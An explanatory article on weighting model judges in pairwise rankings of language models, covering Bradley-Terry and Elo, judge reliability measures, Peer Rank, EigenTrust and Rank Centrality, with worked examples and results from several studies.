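# Weighting judges by their reliability in pairwise rankings of language models

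## Pairwise comparisons, Elo ratings and judges of unequal quality

Researchers often rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by pairwise comparison. A judge, either a person or another language model, sees two answers to the same request and says which is better. A formula then turns thousands of these verdicts into a ranking. The ranked models are called candidates, and several judges whose verdicts are combined in one ranking are called a panel.

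Some judges are much better than others at comparing answers, but equal weighting counts every verdict the same, so a careless judge affects the ranking as much as a careful one. A weighting scheme gives each judge a judge weight, a number that sets how much its verdicts count. Some schemes base this weight on the judge's own standing as a candidate. Others calculate it from which judges favour which candidates, using a method like PageRank, Google's method of scoring web pages by the links between them. Still others estimate it from the verdicts themselves. Equal weighting is the baseline for all of these schemes, and a scheme's added complexity is justified only if it brings the ranking closer to a human one than equal weighting does.

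### Running a comparison

Many tests of language models come with an answer key. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ranking Unraveled* that open-ended tasks such as conversation and creative writing have no key, or none that is easy to define, which pushed the field towards asking people which answer they prefer. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

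Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but more specialised vote in *DSArena*. A user of their site uploads data, asks a question about it and picks one model. The site adds a second model, and both write a full analysis. The site shows the two reports as A and B in random order and hides the models' names until the user has voted. In four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on twelve models. Two sound reports can still differ in clarity or chart quality, and an answer key would not show which one served the user better.

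In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave each model judge the user's request, the two responses and a short rubric that put correctness first, then the explicit instructions in the request, then helpfulness. The rubric included the line "Do not reward length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves." Judges that generate text had to reply with only a verdict and a probability. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, because many models favour one position. Kev-4B, a small judge model, changed 38.6% of its verdicts on one test when the answers were swapped. Averaging the two runs cancels this bias if it is constant.

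### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of a candidate's comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Sun and colleagues counted 324 wins in 366 comparisons for Claude Opus 5, a win rate of 88.5%.

A high win rate can also come from playing weak opponents. How much this matters depends on how evenly matches are spread across the models. Daynauth and colleagues ranked eleven models from a data set in which each had played about 500 matches. Ranking by win rate gave almost the same order as a method that accounts for opponents' strength (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order). On Chatbot Arena data, where models had between 954 and 30,416 matches, the correlation fell to 0.91.

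The usual method that allows for opponents is the Bradley-Terry model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each candidate has a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

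Candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judges' verdicts most probable. With only two candidates, if A won three of four comparisons, the best-fitting odds are 3 to 1, so a − b is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With many candidates, the fit uses all the results at once, and the same number of wins earns a higher score against strong opponents than against weak ones. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score changes no probability. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side.

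Leaderboards tend to show these scores on a scale borrowed from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a typical conversion, multiplying the score by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding 1500. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead about 76%, according to *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026). Sun and colleagues' top two models are 133 points apart, which gives the leader odds of 2.15 to 1, or a 68% chance of winning.

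The model makes two assumptions that matter for weighting. It gives each candidate a single number, so it can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also doesn't account for which judge gave a verdict, so each verdict adds one term to the sum that the fit maximises. The most direct way to weight a judge is to multiply its terms by its judge weight and change nothing else.

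The chess scale comes from the Elo rating, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry but works through the matches one at a time. Before a match, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that fixes the size of the steps.

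Suppose candidates A and B are both rated 1000 and K = 32. The expected result is 0.5 for each. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and moves to 1016, while B drops to 984. A win earns fewer points when it was more expected. A candidate rated 1200 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1000, while the weaker candidate would gain about 24 for winning.

Now A and B play again, and B wins. B's expected result was 0.454, so B gains 17.5 points and finishes at 1001.5, with A at 998.5. Each has beaten the other once, but B is ahead because its win came second. A Bradley-Terry fit to these results gives the two candidates equal scores, because it adds up the verdicts and their order doesn't affect the sum.

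*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. Each Elo update is one step of gradient ascent, a small change to the ratings that increases the quantity the Bradley-Terry fit maximises, but with that quantity computed from a single match. Ratings updated this way rarely settle on fixed values. The full fit has at most one maximum once one candidate's score is fixed.

Giving recent matches more weight makes some sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a language model stays the same throughout a test. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, simulated 1,000 matches between two models and replayed the same results in shuffled orders. The better model's lead was steady when it won 60% of the time, but when it won barely more than half, a single order could rank the weaker model first, and the ratings settled only after averaging over about 100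 orders. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for joke writing, replayed its 10,800 matches in random orders and found that a model's final rating had a standard deviation of about 29.5 points on average, and 37.5 at most. A 30-point lead corresponds to winning 54% of the time, so closely ranked models could change places because of match order alone.

Averaging over many shuffles is the common remedy and mostly works, but it does not always reproduce the fit. Liu and colleagues averaged Elo over 1,000 shuffles of Chatbot Arena votes and still ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the fit ranked Vicuna-7B higher. They attribute this to Koala's many wins over weak models. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers about scientific literature, chose Bradley-Terry over sequential Elo because of the order problem. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms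 for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, used sequential Elo to rank conference papers and list this choice as a limitation.

Daynauth and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with Elo on 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches and found that each did better on one measure. In triples of models where most votes favoured the first over the second and the second over the third, Bradley-Terry kept that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. Elo was better at predicting matches held back from the fit, with an F1 score (a measure of correct prediction, where 1 is best) of 0.90 against 0.82. The researchers attributed this to models with very lopsided records, whose strength Bradley-Terry overestimated. On their smaller, more balanced data set, the two methods predicted equally well.

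### Four meanings of "reliable"

None of these formulas corrects a bad verdict, and model judges vary widely in how often they give one. JudgeBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, so guessing scores 50%. On 350 of these pairs, Subramanian measured accuracies of 70.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning switched on. Some of that gap comes from the reasoning rather than the model, since GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it.

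A gap this large is a reason to weight judges by their accuracy. Suppose a panel decides by simple majority and has one judge as accurate as Opus and two as accurate as Haiku. If their mistakes are independent, the panel is right about 89% of the time, which is less often than the best judge alone.

The same study also shows that weights are hard to choose, because two judges can look equally reliable on one benchmark and very different on another. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes on the answers, GPT-5.6 without reasoning agreed with the human vote 83.1% of the time, and Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, 81.5%. With 313 pairs, that difference is well within chance. On JudgeBench, the same models scored 84.4% and 65.6%. The gap is probably smaller on MT-Bench because people themselves disagree on many of its pairs, which limits how well any judge can score.

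Papers on judge weighting use "reliable" in at least four senses, including those two. Agreement with people is the share of pairs on which a judge sides with a human vote. This is the obvious measure if the aim is a ranking like the one people would produce, but it repeats people's oversights. Sun and colleagues found 37 comparisons in which one report had the better charts and the other the more correct analysis. The human voters chose the more correct report in 40.5% of them, and three model judges chose it in 68% to 78%. However, the same three model judges had decided which report was more correct, so they were likely to do well on this subset.

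Measuring judges by their correctness on questions with known answers avoids that circularity, but pairwise rankings are mainly meant for tasks that have no known answers. Anyone who weights judges by their JudgeBench score is assuming that skill at spotting an error in mathematics carries over to judging an essay.

A judge is self-consistent if it returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same pair. Measuring this takes a few repeat runs and no human labels. However, a judge can be perfectly self-consistent and still useless, for example if it always picks the first answer.

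The last sense of reliability is agreement with the rest of the panel, which can also be measured without labels. Liu and colleagues estimate an "ability" for each human judge alongside the candidates' scores; test theorists would call this a discrimination parameter. They prove that, of two judges who saw the same pairs, the one with the higher estimated ability gave verdicts that fit the overall ranking better. This is a good way to find people who click at random, but it also gives a low ability to a judge who is right when the rest of the panel is wrong.

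These qualities come apart in real judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, put 21 models through the same tests, with any built-in reasoning suppressed. Three of them show the problem:

| Judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Correctness (JudgeBench) | Agreement with itself on repeat runs | Lean towards one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
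| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.645 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

The last column gives the distance from an even split between the two positions, so 0 is ideal. Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent of the 21 judges in the study but had the lowest JudgeBench accuracy. A scheme that rewarded self-consistency would give it the most weight. Llama 3.3 70B was close to the best on agreement with people (0.841) and close to the worst on correctness (0.664).

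Other studies also find that consistent judges can be unreliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same rating on repeat runs more often than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its ratings tracked human ones less well. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges with small edits to the text. Judges picked for their steadiness scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit didn't affect the relevant quality, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit did. A panel of such judges could agree almost perfectly while missing the same changes in quality.

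### Measuring agreement

To test whether weighting helps, researchers need to measure how closely verdicts or whole rankings match human ones. The simplest measure for verdicts is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the judge or panel picks the same answer as the reference, which may be a human vote or a known answer. Many papers exclude pairs that people called a tie.

A judge that guesses at random is right on 50% of two-way verdicts, so some papers prefer Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Kappa can make a judge look much worse than accuracy does. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at one third, but that rate would only lower 0.849 to a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap presumably comes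 from ties, which their accuracy figure excludes.

For rankings the two standard measures are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlation. Both run from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's takes the difference d between each candidate's positions in the two rankings. With n candidates and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

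Kendall's tau is the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose people rank four candidates A, B, C, D and a panel ranks them B, A, C, D. Two candidates are each out by one place, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. If the panel's order is B, C, D, A instead, A has fallen three places. Spearman's rho squares each candidate's change in place, so this large fall counts heavily and rho drops to −0.2, while Kendall's tau drops to 0.

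The choice of measure changes how good a result looks. Huang and Zhou had a model compare 232 conference submissions in pairs and checked the resulting Elo ranking against the human reviewers' scores. For the same ranking, Spearman's correlation was 0.41, Kendall's was 0.285, and 64.5% of pairs were in the right order. Neither correlation depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two neighbouring submissions lowers it by the same amount whether their scores are nearly level or far apart.

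Accuracy on single comparisons is also a poor guide to the final ranking. The three model judges in Sun and colleagues' study each matched the human vote on between 66.2% and 67.2% of 500 comparisons. Separate Bradley-Terry fits to each judge's verdicts gave rankings whose Spearman correlation with the human one was 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two equally accurate judges can distort the ranking by very different amounts, because mistakes spread evenly across candidates shrink the gaps between them but mostly preserve their order, while mistakes that keep favouring the same candidates move those candidates up. The exact figures are weak evidence, though, since with twelve candidates a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

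Judges of unequal quality can still agree on the order. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small models from different companies each marked three candidates' answers to 615 business questions, and all three judges ranked the candidates in the same order, a Kendall correlation of 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because three candidates can be ordered in only six ways. Comparing the judges only with one another also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

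## Peer Rank: weighting judges by their own win rate or Elo rating

When language models judge one another, each judge is also a candidate, so the verdicts that rank the candidates also score the judges. Peer Rank converts each judge's score into its weight. It assumes that a model that writes better answers is also better at comparing other models' answers. Li, Patel and Du (2023) proposed the scheme in *PRD* as an alternative to relying on one strong judge, usually GPT-4 at the time. They adapted it from a method for grading students.

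### Origin in student grading

Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, had online courses in mind, where there are too many students for teachers to mark. Students mark each other's work on a scale from 0 to 1. A student's grade is the average of the marks received, weighted by the grades of the students who gave them. Since those grades depend on other grades in turn, the calculation starts from plain averages and repeats. If X_i is the current grade of student i, and A_ij is the mark that student j gave student i, one step is

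new X_i = (1 − α) × X_i + α × (sum over j of X_j × A_ij) / (sum over j of X_j)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and mostly affects how fast the grades settle.

Suppose six of ten students are good at the subject. They give each other 1 and give the four weak students 0, while the weak students give everyone 1. The good students start with a grade of 1, and the weak ones start at 0.4 because four of the ten students give them 1. In the next weighted average, those four have a combined weight of 1.6 out of 7.6, so the weak students' grade drops to 0.21, and it continues to fall towards 0. This result only holds if at least half the class is good, although Walsh presents it as general. With three good students and seven weak ones, the weak students' grade stops falling at 4/7, or about 0.57.

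A second version of PeerRank adds a bonus for accurate marking, measured by how close a student's marks come to the current grades. Walsh tested it on simulated classes in which a student's chance of marking an answer correctly equalled that student's own grade, so the simulation built in the assumption that better students mark more accurately. With ten to twenty students and true marks averaging 70 out of 100, its error was less than a third of that from plain averaging.

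Weighting probably explains little of that gain. The true marks in this simulation have a standard deviation of only about 4.6 points, so the weights are nearly equal. Plain averaging does badly because it makes the grades too low. A student who deserves 70 gets about 58 from markers who are right 70% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), and the accuracy bonus happens to push the grade back up. Plain averaging can still rank the students correctly if it lowers every grade by about 12 points.

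*Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) tested PeerRank on real essays from online courses and found that it did only about as well as equal weighting. The version with the bonus did worse. Weights based on the students' results in chapter tests did much better than either version.

### The calculation

Li and colleagues replaced the marks with pairwise comparisons. Every model answers every question, and every model judges every pair of answers in both orders, including pairs that contain its own answer. Each judge's verdicts give every candidate a win rate. The algorithm then combines these win rates as follows:

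1. Give every judge the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Multiply the win rate that a candidate got from each judge by that judge's weight, and add up the results. This is the candidate's weighted win rate.
3. Subtract the lowest weighted win rate from all of them, then divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest. This is min-max scaling, and it puts the best candidate at 1 and the worst at 0.
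4. Divide the scaled numbers by their sum, so that they add up to 1. These are the new judge weights.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the weights stop changing.

Take three models that judge one another and give these win rates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Judge C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

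Each judge ranks itself first. When each judge has a weight of one third, the candidates' win rates are 0.633, 0.550 and 0.317. Min-max scaling turns these into 1, 0.737 and 0, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.58, 0.42 and 0.

In the second round only judges A and B count. The weighted win rates for A, B and C become 0.773, 0.556 and 0.171, and their weights become 0.61, 0.39 and 0. After a few more rounds the weights settle near 0.62, 0.38 and 0, with final win rates of 0.79, 0.54 and 0.17. The order is still A, B, C, as with equal weighting, but A's lead over B has grown from 0.08 to 0.24.

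### Why the last-placed judge loses its vote

Judge C's weight fell to 0 after one round because candidate C came last. Min-max scaling always sets the lowest win rate to 0, even if the last two candidates were almost level, and in a panel of two it gives the winner all the weight. The calculation would be the same if C wrote poor answers but were the best judge of the three.

Without step 3, the weights in the example would settle at 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. Judge C would still have the lowest weight, but its judgments in favor of candidate C would have some effect on the ranking.

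The scaling step also affects whether the weights converge. Li and colleagues include a proof that they do, but it covers an iteration without min-max scaling. Under mild conditions, the weights in that simpler iteration do converge to an eigenvector of the table of win rates, meaning a set of weights that another round leaves unchanged. Li and colleagues also credit Walsh with a proof of convergence, but Walsh proved only what properties the grades must have if they converge.

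With min-max scaling, the weights can alternate forever. Suppose there are two models, A and B, and each usually prefers the other's answers when judging. A wins 30% of the comparisons judged by A and 80% of those judged by B. With equal weights, A's win rate is 55%, so scaling gives A all the weight. Now only A's verdicts count, so A's win rate drops to 30% and all the weight moves to B. Under B's verdicts alone, A's win rate rises to 80%, so all the weight returns to A and the cycle repeats. Without scaling, the same verdicts lead to stable weights of 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B.

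This is an extreme case, and Li and colleagues report that the scores converged in their experiments. But the proof doesn't guarantee convergence, so anyone using Peer Rank on a new panel should check that the weights have stopped changing.

### The Elo version

The second form of Peer Rank uses Elo ratings in place of win rates. All candidates start at 1000, and after each verdict candidate A's new rating is

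R_A + w × K × (S − E)

This is the ordinary Elo update with one extra factor, w, the judge's weight divided by the panel's mean weight. Li and colleagues set K to 32, so a verdict between two equally rated candidates moves each of them by 16 points if the judge has average weight, and by 32 if it has twice the average. After each pass through all the verdicts, the normalised ratings become the new judge weights, and the ratings start again from 1000 for the next pass.

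Under Elo, doubling a judge's weight is almost the same as counting its verdict twice. Two ordinary verdicts in a row for the same candidate would earn it 16 points and then 14.5, because the second win is less surprising, while a single verdict with doubled weight would earn it 32. In a Bradley-Terry fit, doubling a verdict's weight is exactly the same as counting it twice.

The larger steps also make Elo more sensitive to match order. In a panel of five, a judge with half the total weight has w = 2.5, so one of its late verdicts can move two equally rated candidates by 40 points each.

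### Tests against human rankings

Li and colleagues tested Peer Rank on the 80 Vicuna questions, an open-ended set that ranges from email writing to mathematics. Five models served as both candidates and judges: GPT-4, Claude-1, Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2. All of them date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They compared the resulting Elo ratings with ratings based on human votes:

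| Candidate | GPT-4 as the only judge | Equal weighting | Peer Rank | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1282 | 1165 | 1213 | 1236 |
| Claude-1 | 1150 | 1104 | 1125 | 1127 |
| Vicuna-13B | 883 | 930 | 912 | 920 |
| GPT-3.5 | 890 | 919 | 894 | 868 |
| PaLM-2 | 804 | 881 | 856 | 847 |
| Mean gap to human rating | 34 | 38 | 14 | |

Weighting cut the mean gap to the human ratings from about 38 points to 14. However, equal weighting had already put all five models in the same order as the human ratings, so Peer Rank had no ranking mistakes to correct. GPT-4 as the only judge got one pair in the wrong order, placing GPT-3.5 seven points above Vicuna-13B.

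Peer Rank ordered the candidates as humans did, which Li and colleagues take as support for their assumption that better candidates are better judges. This support is weak, because weighting all judges equally gave the same order without using that assumption.

Weighting mostly spread the ratings out. The gap between the first and last model was 284 points with equal weighting, 357 with Peer Rank and 389 in the human ratings. Multiplying each equal-weight rating's distance from 1000 by 1.36 would also have cut the mean difference from the human ratings to about 14 points. This rescaling can't replace Peer Rank, because the factor of 1.36 comes from the human ratings, which Peer Rank doesn't use. But it shows that the improvement was almost entirely in the size of the gaps between models. That helps in predicting how often one model will beat another, but doesn't matter to someone who only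 wants the order.

The final weights in the win-rate version were very uneven. GPT-4 had 48.8% of the total weight, Claude-1 37.7%, Vicuna-13B about 8%, GPT-3.5 about 5% and PaLM-2 none. Claude-1 had about seven times the weight of GPT-3.5 even though it agreed with the human votes slightly less often.

These weights depend heavily on which models are in the panel, because min-max scaling measures each judge's score relative to the lowest score. If a sixth model had joined and lost every comparison, and nothing else had changed, the next round of scaling would have cut GPT-4's share from 49% to 28% and raised PaLM-2's from zero to 14%, even though none of the five original judges had become better or worse.

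A second test used three models of similar strength, and this time weighting changed their order. Human votes put Vicuna-13B first at 1058, then Zephyr, another small open model, at 1000, and GPT-3.5 at 941. Equal weighting put Zephyr ahead of Vicuna-13B, 1010 to 999. Peer Rank restored the human order, with Vicuna-13B at 1011 and Zephyr at 1007, but this 4-point lead is much smaller than the 58-point lead from human votes. It corresponds to winning 50.6% of the time, and match order alone can move a rating by far more than 4 points.

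The last comparison used single verdicts between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. The verdict matched the human vote 46.25% of the time with Peer Rank, 43.75% with equal weighting, and 35% with GPT-4 as the only judge. If all 80 questions counted, Peer Rank matched the human vote on only two more questions than equal weighting did, 37 against 35. The figures are presumably this low in part because people could also call a tie.

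The weighted panel was right 67.3% of the time on comparisons across all the models, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4, the best single judge. Li and colleagues give no figure for an equally weighted panel on this test, so the three-point gain may come from having more judges rather than from the weights.

The human votes are a noisy reference too. Most come from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), in which three paid people judged each pair. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.42), and it was lower when both answers came from strong models. The researchers also compared some of the answers themselves and disagreed with one another about many of them.

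Li and colleagues collected the votes on Claude-1's answers separately. One of their annotation forms showed people GPT-4's reviews of the same answers. This may have biased the human votes towards GPT-4's reviews, which would make any scheme that gives GPT-4 half the weight look better than it is.

Other researchers got more favourable results in a larger test. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied Peer Rank's win-rate weights to 15 models, which form 105 pairs. On questions from Chatbot Arena, Peer Rank put 17 pairs in the wrong order relative to the human ranking, compared with 24 when every vote counted equally. This raised Kendall's correlation from 0.54 to 0.68. On two other question sets, the number of wrong pairs fell from 22 to 17 and from 22 to 19.

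This is better evidence than the five-model test because the unweighted order contained mistakes, and weighting corrected some of them. The three results aren't independent, though, because they all involve the same 15 models. The panel also included several very weak judges, such as Dolly-12B and LLaMA-13B, and reducing the influence of weak judges helps more when there are many of them.

### Self-votes

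Peer Rank lets each judge vote on its own answers, which seems to risk self-preference. Li and colleagues found that setting each judge's weight on its own answers to zero made the results worse, but they don't say by how much.

Their published win rates suggest a reason. With all five judges weighted equally, GPT-4 won 74.9% of its comparisons. Its own verdicts gave it 85.6%, so the other four judges must have given it about 72.2% on average. Human votes gave it 82.2%. GPT-4 overrated itself by 3.4 points, but the other judges underrated it by about ten, so removing its self-votes would have moved its score further from the human one. This could easily be different in a panel whose other judges are better at recognising the best answers.

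More recent systems usually leave self-votes out. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark each other's answers from 1 to 10. They gave all judges equal weight and excluded self-ratings from the ranking. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, the marks a model got from its peers had a correlation of 0.904 with its accuracy, compared with 0.538 for the marks it gave itself.

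So self-ratings were much less informative than peer ratings in this panel. Including them might not have done much harm, since each would have been one of twelve equal votes. Self-ratings can have more influence under Peer Rank's weighting, which gave GPT-4 almost half the total weight in judging its own answers in the five-model test.

### Cost and a larger version

The other practical problem is the number of verdicts. N models form N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, and all N models judge each pair, so the number of verdicts grows with the cube of N. Five models and 80 questions, with each pair judged in both orders, take 8,000 verdicts. Fifty models would take 9.8 million. Li and colleagues suggest using a fixed number of judges, picked at random or from the top of the current ranking, so that the number of verdicts grows only with the square of N. Picking from the top is a crude form of weighting,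 since every model below the cut-off gets a weight of zero.

*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the models as judges but compares fewer pairs. It starts with a full ranking of six models and adds the others one at a time. It first compares each new model with the one in the middle of the list, using the rest of the list as judges. If the new model wins, the next comparison is with the middle of the upper half, and if it loses, with the middle of the lower half. This continues until the model has an approximate place, and comparisons with its immediate neighbours then fix the exact position. On the MT-Bench questions this took 521,495 judgements, compared with 2,245,874 for comparing every pair, and the ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena equally well (a Spearman correlation of 0.957 against 0.956).

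Yin and colleagues also weight each judge by its own normalised Elo rating, updating the weights as the ratings change. They apply the weights inside a Bradley-Terry fit, which avoids the problem of match order. Models don't vote on their own matches.

On MT-Bench, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.957 with weights and 0.949 without them. On mathematics, it was 0.959 with weights and 0.953 without them. The MT-Bench gain of 0.008 is small but probably real, because the correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across five random orders of adding the models.

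The same study reran Peer Rank and got correlations of 0.851 on 15 models and 0.892 on 30, well below Decentralized Arena's 0.957 and 0.967. Weighting can't explain much of that difference, since both systems weight judges by their own standing and Decentralized Arena's correlation falls by less than 0.01 without the weights. Decentralized Arena also uses different questions and many more judges, and Yin and colleagues found that its agreement with Chatbot Arena rose steadily as the number of judges increased from 8 to 26.

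## PageRank-like schemes: EigenTrust and EigenBench

Without its min-max step, Peer Rank becomes a much older calculation in which each judge divides its approval among the candidates, and approval from a judge with high standing counts for more. Edmund Landau introduced the idea for chess tournaments in 1895, and Google made it famous with PageRank.

PageRank scores a web page by the share of time a hypothetical reader, clicking links at random, would spend on it in the long run. A link from a high-scoring page therefore counts for more than a link from a low-scoring one, though a page with many links splits its influence among them. The same method can weight judges if language models replace web pages and favourable verdicts replace links.

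### The trust matrix

The version that researchers have applied to language models comes from file sharing. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it to identify users who hand out fake files. Each user counts the good downloads from every other user and subtracts the bad ones. EigenTrust sets negative totals to zero and divides each user's totals by their sum, so everyone has one unit of trust to give out. Without the division, a malicious user could give its friends arbitrarily high scores.

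The resulting table is the trust matrix, T. Its entry T_ij is the share of judge i's approval that goes to candidate j, and each row adds up to 1. The overall trust in j is then

t_j = sum over i of t_i × T_ij

This definition is circular, like Peer Rank's, and can be solved the same way, by repeatedly multiplying the current trust values by the matrix. The first round averages everyone's direct opinions. The second gives more weight to the opinions of people who did well in the first, and so on. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, Kamvar and colleagues found that the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

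Making each row add up to 1 loses some information. A judge that finds all the candidates excellent has the same row as one that finds them all mediocre. In a file-sharing network, a zero can also mean a bad experience or no experience.

The three-judge example from Peer Rank shows the calculation. The average win rate is always one half, so each judge's three win rates add up to 1.5, and dividing them by 1.5 gives a trust matrix:

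| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Judge C | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

If A, B and C each start with a trust of one third, the first round gives them 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21. These are the equal-weight win rates divided by 1.5, so stopping here would reproduce equal weighting. The second round gives 0.46, 0.37 and 0.18, and the values settle at about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. The later rounds raise A's trust, lower C's and barely change B's, so the order stays the same.

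Without min-max scaling, using win rates also limits how unequal the weights can get. With N candidates, a row of win rates adds up to N/2, so a candidate that wins every comparison gets only 2/N of each judge's approval. No judge can therefore have more than twice the average weight. A trust matrix built in another way need not have this limit.

### Unique answers and teleportation

Repeated multiplication doesn't always lead to a single answer. Suppose judges A and B approve only of each other, and so do judges C and D. No weight then moves between the two pairs, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. The answer is unique if the walk can get from any judge to any other, directly or through intermediaries. Mathematicians call a matrix with this property irreducible.

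The walk must also not cycle with a fixed period. If a panel has only two judges and each gives all its approval to the other, the only solution is equal weights, but a calculation that starts with unequal weights will swap them forever. Neither problem arises if every judge gives every candidate some approval, which is usually true of language models, since even a weak one wins some comparisons.

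A judge that approves only of itself is a more serious problem. The walk can reach that judge but never leave it, so the judge ends up with all the weight if the others give it even a little approval. Web pages that link only to one another trap PageRank's reader in the same way.

PageRank's remedy is teleportation. At each step, the reader has a small chance of jumping to a random page instead of following a link. EigenTrust does something similar, but the jump goes to a few users whom the network's designers already trust. If a is the chance of a jump and p_j is the chance that it lands on j, one round becomes

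new t_j = (1 − a) × (sum over i of t_i × T_ij) + a × p_j

Kamvar and colleagues call these pre-trusted users essential, because they guarantee convergence and break up groups whose members praise one another. They report that EigenTrust still cut fake downloads substantially when up to 70% of users were colluding. However, the method depends on choosing the right pre-trusted users, because if one of them belonged to the colluding group, the jumps would send trust straight to that group.

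Jumping to all judges with equal probability requires no such knowledge, but it pulls the weights towards equality. With a 15% chance of jumping, the weights in the three-judge example become 0.44, 0.36 and 0.19. With a 100% chance, all three judges would have the same weight. Choosing the probability of uniform teleportation therefore means choosing a point between PageRank-like weights and equal ones.

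### Random walks that don't weight judges by approval

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) also uses a random walk, but the walk moves between candidates to rank them, and judges have no weights. From candidate i, the walk picks one of i's opponents and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons between the two that the opponent won. Otherwise it stays at i. The walk spends more time on candidates that win often, especially against other strong candidates.

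If A won three of four comparisons with B, the walk moves from B to A with probability 0.75 and from A to B with probability 0.25. It therefore spends three quarters of its time on A, which gives A odds of 3 to 1 over B, the same as a Bradley-Terry fit. With more candidates, the two methods still agree if there are enough verdicts and the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model.

To make opponents comparable, the method divides every moving probability by the largest number of opponents that any candidate has faced. This choice affects accuracy. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as a full Bradley-Terry fit, while several very similar random walks and ranking by win rate still had errors no matter how often each pair was compared. The method gives a unique answer if comparisons connect all the candidates, directly or indirectly,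 and each candidate in a compared pair has won at least once.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) lists Rank Centrality with Elo and Bradley-Terry as a way to turn verdicts into a ranking of language models. Like them, it accounts for the strength of a candidate's opponents, whereas EigenTrust accounts for the standing of the judges.

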